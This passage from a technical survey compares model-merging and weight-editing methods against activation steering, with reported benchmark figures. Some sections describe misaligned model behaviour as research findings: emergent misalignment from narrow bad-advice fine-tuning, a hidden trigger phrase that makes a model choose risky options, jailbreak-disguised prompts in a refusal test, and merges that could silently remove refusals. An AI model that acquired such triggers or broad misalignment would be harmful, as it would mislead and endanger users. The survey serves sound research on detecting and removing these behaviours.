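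TIES removed almost none of the targeted behaviour from T5-Small. With a single task vector, there are no sign conflicts to resolve, so TIES only trims the vector, which discards part of the edit. Merging tools may therefore be a poor choice for suppressing a behaviour.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain the success of TaLoS. A rival sparse method, which trains the weights most important to the task, scored 64.9% for task addition with the smallest CLIP model, below ordinary fine-tuning. TaLoS was also fast, taking about a quarter of the time per training step on ViT-L/14 and half on T5-Large. It can't reduce conflict between weight differences from models that have already been fine-tuned.

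*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) applies a similar idea to adapters. On an input from task 1 with activations h₁, the second task's adapter adds B₂A₂h₁ to the output. The method chooses A₂ before fine-tuning so that A₂h₁ is small on samples from task 1, and leaves B₂ trainable. It can't reduce B₂A₂h₁ to zero because real activations vary in every available direction. It also needs data from the other task.

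### Splitting off the shared part

Damirchi and colleagues' decomposition deals with overlap between finished task vectors, and their method for identifying shared directions is the part relevant to merging. For each weight matrix, they take the output directions U_i of each task vector and form the projection P_i = U_iU_iᵀ, which keeps whatever lies along those directions and removes the rest. They then multiply the projections. A direction that every task vector uses passes through the product unchanged (eigenvalue 1), and a direction that one of them lacks is removed (eigenvalue 0).

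Real directions rarely match exactly, so anything above 0.85 counts as shared. For two task vectors, this means directions within about 23° of each other. Projecting a task vector onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and subtracting that part leaves the unique one.

With eight CLIP tasks, adding the shared parts as extra vectors raised task arithmetic's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.6%. It raised the accuracy of AdaMerging, which fits coefficients on unlabelled data, from 70.1% to 75.1% with one coefficient per task vector and from 80.1% to 82.5% with one per layer. But under task arithmetic, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.3% to 88.5%. Some of the improvement may come simply from having more coefficients to fit, because each of the 28 pairs of task vectors adds a vector with its own coefficient.

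Whether to keep the shared or the unique parts of task vectors depends on the purpose. In a test on ten image datasets, Damirchi and colleagues left out each dataset's own task vector and combined the others. Whole task vectors scored 58.3%, shared parts alone 61.5% and unique parts alone 55.3%, so the shared parts were the most useful for a new task. For removing toxicity from Llama 2, however, the shared part was the one to leave out, and identifying it with fewer comparison models did more damage to the control tasks.

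The decomposition compares the output directions that deltas use but ignores the sign of the change, so it classes +u and −u as entirely shared. This is a problem for centroid edits because the method then combines the shared parts with a weighted average, and +u and −u cancel as before.

### DV-BASI: further training of a merged model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, begin where other methods finish, with a merged model θ₀. Their algorithm, DV-BASI, takes the difference between θ₀ and the pretrained weights, splits it into blocks, and learns one coefficient for each block by gradient training:

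θ₁ = θ₀ + Λ₀(θ₀ − θ_pre)

Here Λ₀ multiplies every entry in a block by that block's coefficient. When accuracy stops improving, the algorithm computes the new difference θ₁ − θ_pre and repeats the process. The idea is that the accumulated difference points in a direction that has already helped, so it can move the model past a point where training has stalled.

DV-BASI can start from CLIP models merged with aTLAS, which also learns coefficients for blocks. It raised their average accuracy on eight tasks by 0.6 to 2.5 points without labels and by 0.2 to 4.3 points with them. When subtracting a task with labels, it lowered the remaining accuracy on that task from 19.4% to 10.7% in the smallest model and from 17.8% to 12.6% in the largest. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to about 5%, leaving the models unusable.

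Some of the merged models did slightly better on average than separately fine-tuned ones. However, Wang, Gao and colleagues say they chose the best checkpoint by its performance on "the validation/test set", so this selection may partly explain the smaller gains.

The equation also limits what the method can do. Rearranged, it reads

θ₁ = θ_pre + (1 + Λ₀)(θ₀ − θ_pre)

Each later round multiplies the same blocks by another factor, so however long DV-BASI runs, it only rescales blocks of the original merged delta. A change that cancelled out across a whole block stays at zero. If aTLAS uses the same blocks, it could have reached every model that DV-BASI reaches, so DV-BASI's gain over it comes from a better search and not from a wider choice of edits.

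### Tests on public language models

Most of these repairs proved themselves on a handful of clearly separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata tried six merging methods on messier material: 12 public checkpoints for each of four Llama and Qwen models, with overlapping or conflicting purposes. The table shows the average change from the unedited model, in points, over 16 benchmarks:

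| Method | 2 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

The last three methods use the singular value decomposition of the deltas. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each delta and makes them orthogonal to those of the others. Iso-C gives every direction of the merged delta the same strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker ones.

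"Task arithmetic" here meant averaging the deltas with λ = 1, which is a global centroid edit. Because the deltas were nearly orthogonal, averaging them hardly changed the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that the simplest method is best. When Hitit and colleagues added the deltas without dividing by their number, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

TIES instead tends to make the edit larger, as in the four-weight example. Trimming removes the small entries that would have pulled the average towards zero, and the election removes the opposing ones. Hitit and colleagues found that the accuracy of TIES fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, and they used 0.1 in the main comparison. They report no such search for TSV-Merge or Iso-C, which ran at λ = 1 and moved the weights several times as far. The results may reflect the length of the edits as much as the methods themselves, and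 a comparison at equal lengths would settle this.

Conflict mattered less when each checkpoint had a clear specialty. For three mathematics and three medical versions of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, merging all six together gave almost the same scores in each field as merging only that field's three versions.

All 16 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or common sense, so they don't measure behaviour such as refusing requests. The checkpoints for the smaller Llama model included two with directly conflicting changes, one trained for safety and another altered to stop it refusing requests. A merged model could have lost its refusals, or gained new ones, with no effect on the average score.

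### Do angles predict interference?

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the angle between two deltas nor a measure of their orthogonality was much use for predicting how accurate the merged model would be. If overlapping directions caused the conflict, the angle should have predicted how well the deltas combined. The study used adapters for separate fields of knowledge on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and compared a plain average with a rule that averages the directions of the updates and sets the length separately. The two rules gave more similar results when the adapters were more closely aligned.

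This is weak evidence, because the models could hardly do the task. Merged Llama models answered about 0.5% of short factual questions correctly and merged Mistral models about 1.2% with either rule, and scores this close to zero leave little room for a difference to appear. The two rules are also similar. If the adapters have equal lengths, both rules move the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far. Neither makes the updates orthogonal, so the comparison can't show that doing so would fail. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that interference arises in shared non-linear representations, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

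*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) reports more encouraging results. An adapter's directions stabilize within the first 10% of training, although its length then grows several-fold, and directions and gradients measured at that point predict how well adapters will merge. Because average results hide how badly the worst pair merges, the paper's method keeps adapters that merge badly separate instead of merging them all.

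The two results are compatible if the gradients contain information about the other task's activations. The interference term B₂A₂h₁ depends on those activations, and the angle between weight differences contains no information about them. Zhu and colleagues found that interference changed with the prompt, which suggests the same explanation.

### What each repair can recover

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Can it restore what a plain average lost? |
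|---|---|---|
| Larger λ, DV-BASI | Scale | No, both only rescale the merged delta |
| TIES | Scale and sign conflict | Only for the side that wins each weight |
| DARE | Redundant entries | No, the expected edit is the same |
| KnOTS | Misaligned LoRA updates | Only with a step such as TIES |
| Shared and unique parts | Overlap | Yes, if the part survives in a separate delta |
| TaLoS | Overlap | No, it requires new fine-tuning |

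Anyone editing a model should therefore keep the individual deltas, because no repair method can determine from the average alone whether a behaviour cancelled out or was never there.

Merging cannot resolve some conflicts, even with all the deltas available. If the corrections for two topics are +u and −u, as in the earlier history and medicine example, every weighted sum of them helps one topic at the expense of the other. TIES would pick the larger side. Training again on both topics might produce a weight change that serves both, since the effect of a weight edit can depend on the input. That change would have to lie in a direction that neither delta contains.

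## Edits built from activation directions

A weight edit can also start from a steering vector s for some trait instead of from fine-tuned deltas, as Perin and colleagues' Training-Free Task Vector does. The simplest such edit adds a matrix of rank 1 to a weight matrix:

ΔW = s·kᵀ

For an input z, this adds (kᵀz)·s to the output. The change is always along s and scales with the dot product kᵀz, so unlike with activation steering, we can choose which inputs trigger the edit by choosing k.

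For example, let W be a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and let s = (1, 0), so that the first output number measures the trait. Choose k = (0.6, 0.8) and add 0.2·s·kᵀ to W. The last column shows steering by (1, 0) for comparison:

| Input z | kᵀz | Original output | After the weight edit | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (5, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 5) |
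| (−3, −4) | −5 | (−5, 0) | (−6, 0) | (−4, 0) |

The first input triggers the edit and the second does not. With k = (0.8, −0.6), the second would trigger it and the first would not. The method also risks pushing the output further away from the trait, as it does on the third input, where kᵀz is negative. Steering still pushes the output towards the trait on that input.

### How Steer2Edit chooses and scales its edits

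A language model has many thousands of components, and each needs its own k and its own strength. *Steer2Edit* treats every attention head and every single neuron as a component and sets k proportional to Wᵀs, which in the example is exactly (0.6, 0.8). The edit then responds most to the inputs on which the component already writes most strongly along s. If s and k both have length 1, the edited matrix is

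W + λ·s·kᵀ = (I + c·s·sᵀ)W, where c = λ / ‖Wᵀs‖

This multiplies the component's output along s by 1 + c (1.2 in the example) and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron passes on only one number, so there is no input direction to choose, and the edit changes only what the neuron writes when it is active.

To distribute the strength, the method gives each component a score, g = cos(s, Wμ), where μ is the component's average input. A positive score means that the component usually writes towards the trait, so the edit strengthens it. A negative score means that it usually writes against the trait, so the edit weakens it. The strength is

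λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the overall size of the edit and α controls how many components it leaves untouched. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.33, and any score between −0.2 and 0.2 gets nothing.

The main safety test used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and prompts disguised by two jailbreak methods. The control score is average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. ITI and AUSteer also act on selected parts of the model, but change its activations while it runs.

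| Method | Harmful requests refused | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| *Steer2Edit* | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The weight edit had the best refusal rate. On the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, it raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered the control score from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering that model at a moderate strength raised refusals to only 78.9%, with a control score of 48.1%. On a Qwen model that also takes images, the edit raised refusals from 73.9% to 98.2% with almost no loss in control score. *Steer2Edit* reports that, across its main experiments, its edits beat the best steering method at equal control scores by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

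The steering vector for safety comes from comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones, so it also contains the difference in topic. This may be why the edited Llama 2 refused 66.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, up from 60.1%. Steering did worse. At a strength that brought refusals of harmful requests to 80.1%, the steered model also refused 76.0% of the harmless prompts.

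On the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the method's own k gave a better balance between refusals and control score than two alternatives. With k set to the average input, the model refused almost as many harmful requests (87.9%), but its control score fell to 21.8%. With k set to the matrix's strongest input direction, the control score was 34.4%, but refusals fell to 66.4%. All three choices gave similar results for making Gemma 2 more truthful. The same comparison on one reasoning model is weak evidence about input directions, because the edit there changed only neurons, which have none. The way components were scored had a more consistent effect. Replacing the cosine with a plain dot product let the layers with the largest outputs dominate the edit, and the average control score over six models fell from 54% to 9%.

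The edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed neurons across many layers. A global centroid edit uses a single coefficient for the whole model, so it can't reflect such differences.

### When an activation shift can replace a weight change

*Steer2Edit* turns an activation direction into a weight change. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when the reverse is possible. They analysed the gated MLP, a block of layers found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It computes

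GLU(h) = W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here h is the input, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. If steering shifts the input by a small Δh, the output changes to first order by

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

Small changes to the weights give the same expression, with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_gΔh and (ΔW_u)h in place of W_uΔh, plus an extra term, (ΔW_d)m. This term appears because fine-tuning can also change the last matrix, W_d, which a shift at the input leaves unchanged. A shift added after the MLP can supply this term.

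The equivalence therefore holds only for small changes, and only if the shift is added at a suitable place. Adila and colleagues recommend the end of the whole block, where the MLP's output is added to the activations that bypassed it, because fine-tuning changes the attention layers too. In one Llama model they measured, the MLP supplied at most 70% of the size of a block's output. The shift must also depend on the input, since (ΔW_g)h varies with h. A constant steering vector matches the weight change only if this variation doesn't matter.

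Their experiments show how much input dependence matters on ordinary tasks. They trained small adapters that add an input-dependent shift after every block, using about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. On six reasoning and question-answering tests, these adapters averaged within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. Single constant vectors, similar to the trained shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues, averaged roughly 2 to 5 points below it. The gap was widest for Qwen 3 on ListOps, which requires evaluating long nested lists of operations. The constant vectors scored 65.3% there, the input-dependent adapters 74.0% and full fine-tuning 77.1%.

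These adapters learned their shifts from data, so the results don't show that anyone can convert a finished task vector into a shift without loss. The two kinds of edit also differ beyond first order. If x is the signal that bypasses the MLP and F(x) is the MLP's contribution, changing the MLP's last matrix changes only F(x). A linear shift after the block acts on the sum x + F(x) and generally can't treat the two parts separately.

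### Converting LoRA adapters into steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, did convert finished weight changes. Suppose a model has several LoRA adapters, each with its own coefficient λ_k. The activations at a chosen layer are then approximately

h(x; λ) ≈ h(x; 0) + Σ_k λ_k · ∂h(x; 0)/∂λ_k

Each derivative measures how the activations start to change as the user increases the strength of one adapter. It depends on the prompt x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts and use the average as that adapter's steering vector. To apply several behaviours, they add the vectors.

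The conversion introduces two errors. Activations may not change linearly with the coefficients, and averaging discards variation between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors in terms of second derivatives, then try to reduce those derivatives with a merging method called HeRD-Merging. It adds a trained low-rank correction for every combination of adapters, multiplied by the product of their coefficients. The first stage trains the corrections to make the merged model's word probabilities match a blend of the separate models'. The second stage scales the corrections to reduce curvature and variation between prompts. The corrections have no first-order effect at λ = 0, so the conversion needs a more general version of the expansion to account for them.

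The researchers trained adapters for three styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points, and archaic, pompous language. They switched each style on or off in all eight combinations and had classifiers check whether the requested styles appeared. The table gives average adherence for steering at a single layer:

| Model | First-order, plain task arithmetic | First-order, HeRD-Merging | Best other steering method |
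|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4% | 64.7% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8% | 32.0% | 31.3% |

HeRD-Merging helped a lot on Qwen, where most of its gain came from archaic language (56.2% to 77.8%). It added 1.8 points on Mistral and almost nothing on Gemma. It also beat other steering methods by a large margin only on Qwen. Still, a direction derived from trained weights was at least as good as one derived by comparing activations, which fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that trained shifts beat averaged activation differences.

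The same kinds of adapters did far better when merged as weights. Averaged over the three models, adherence was 78.2% for plain task arithmetic and 79.9% for HeRD-Merging, compared with 42.6% and 46.4%, respectively, for the steering vectors made from them. Adherence fell most for analogies, from 74.2% with task arithmetic to 20.2% after conversion. Part of this gap arises because the vectors steer at one layer while the merged adapters act at all of them, so it doesn't measure the approximation error alone. Still, the results count against replacing a weight edit with one vector. The classifiers scored only style, so a wrong answer in bullet points counted as a success.

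### Adapters that behave like constant vectors

A constant vector seems to work nearly as well as some adapters. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where a model fine-tuned on indirect clues learns the general idea behind them. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios later describes itself as risk-seeking. In other tasks, the model had to identify a city from its distances to other cities, or a numerical function from its inputs and outputs.

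In one experiment, researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and recorded the vector it added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, meaning that they pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions.

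This shows that the adapter adds almost a single direction, but the amount it adds may still vary between inputs. For example, the edit s·kᵀ gives cosines of exactly 1 or −1 for any inputs that trigger it, even if it adds five units of s for one input and subtracts five for another. Gröger and colleagues also found that adapters with random weights move activations in a fairly uniform direction.

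Wang and colleagues got better evidence by removing the adapter and adding one fixed vector extracted from it instead. On the function task, this vector worked about as well as the adapter at early layers, though it was less reliable and generalised worse overall. Vectors trained directly did at least as well as the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks. For cities and functions, however, the vector, though fixed, acted only on the code name that stood for the hidden city or function.

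A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. A vector added at the last position, whether or not the trigger was there, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing what the attention layers look for. Restoring the original attention queries removed the effect. (Neither the vector nor the adapter made the model able to report that it had such a trigger, which was the purpose of the task.)

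Two other results matter for averaging edits. Vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds had low cosine similarity, so several different directions can have the same effect. The trained vectors also barely resembled the obvious guess, the activations for the real city or function minus those for its code name, although that guess also worked well at early layers.

### Filtering a persona direction out of training

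Writing a known direction into the weights can therefore produce a behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether blocking such a direction in the weights prevents emergent misalignment. In this effect, fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Nadaf worked with Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) before any such fine-tuning. The model read identical responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations for four unrelated fields shared a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated as coherent but misaligned:

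| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace in the same way | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the activations of the original model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |

In the third row, the filter acted on every training step, so the matrices that write into the activations could not change along the subspace. The model still learned its narrow task and became broadly misaligned. In a separate experiment, Nadaf filtered finished deltas by subtracting the persona component from the weight changes of three public adapters. That component made up only 0.3% of the total, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment either.

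The mismatch suggests that the direction in which a behaviour appears in activations can differ from the direction of the weight updates that produce it. Suppose the persona direction is (1, 0), and a later layer that training leaves unchanged maps (0, 1) to (1, 0). Updates to an earlier matrix can then produce the persona by changing that matrix's output only along (0, 1). Filtering (1, 0) out of those updates removes nothing, but removing (1, 0) from the activations after the later layer removes the whole effect.

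This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found. Their trained vectors show that an adapter can add nearly the same direction for every input, and that this direction can differ from the one an editor would get by comparing activations. An editor can add a trait with any direction that works, but preventing or removing a trait requires dealing with every way the model can produce it. Negation with a weight edit built from a single activation direction may leave some of those ways intact.

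Nadaf's result doesn't rule out removing misalignment with weight edits. The filter used one simple translation of the activation subspace into weights, and that translation overlapped with the direction of misalignment about as much as expected by chance. The fine-tuning updates were concentrated in other weight directions, which nobody has yet tried to edit after training. The comparison between activations and weights is also uneven, since the activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiments only two. All the results come from one model. The successful intervention was also imprecise, since it reduced the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach from 90% adherence to zero. It may therefore have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

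The same study includes a small test of combining weight differences for a shared behaviour. Nadaf fine-tuned separate adapters on bad data from four fields, added them by task arithmetic, and measured how much more probable misaligned answers became. The sum raised this probability less than three of the four adapters did individually, and less than a single adapter trained on a mixture of all four fields. A centroid edit might cause a similar loss, but the measure doesn't distinguish well between harmful and harmless training. Fine-tuning on harmless data from four fields raised the probability almost as much as the sum of the harmful adapters did.

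### Differences between models

Researchers have tested most of these methods on only a few models, and activation methods have often transferred poorly to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three activation methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. One of the three is called "task vectors", but it uses Hendel and colleagues' activation vectors, not weight differences.

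Da Silva and colleagues used 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They asked how often a vector, inserted into a prompt without examples, recovered the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. Function vectors, the second method, are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that reached each level at the best layer:

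| Method | At least half of the accuracy | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors (activations) | 69% | 35% | 16% |
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% | 28% |

These figures are best cases because they use the best layer and settings for each model and task. Even so, task vectors recovered accuracy less consistently than Hendel and colleagues' original results suggested. The best layer varied widely. Instruction tuning tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, but otherwise the researchers found no architectural feature that explained which models would respond. The third method, DoLa, which compares a model's early and late layers to favour factual answers, clearly helped the first Llama model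 but did little for most of the others.

This evidence is relevant to edits such as *Steer2Edit* and the Training-Free Task Vector, which depend on first finding a useful activation direction, but it doesn't measure how reliable weight edits are. Perin and colleagues tested their edits for character traits on four models. If those edits vary as much as activation vectors do, four models are too few to predict how the edits would work on a fifth.
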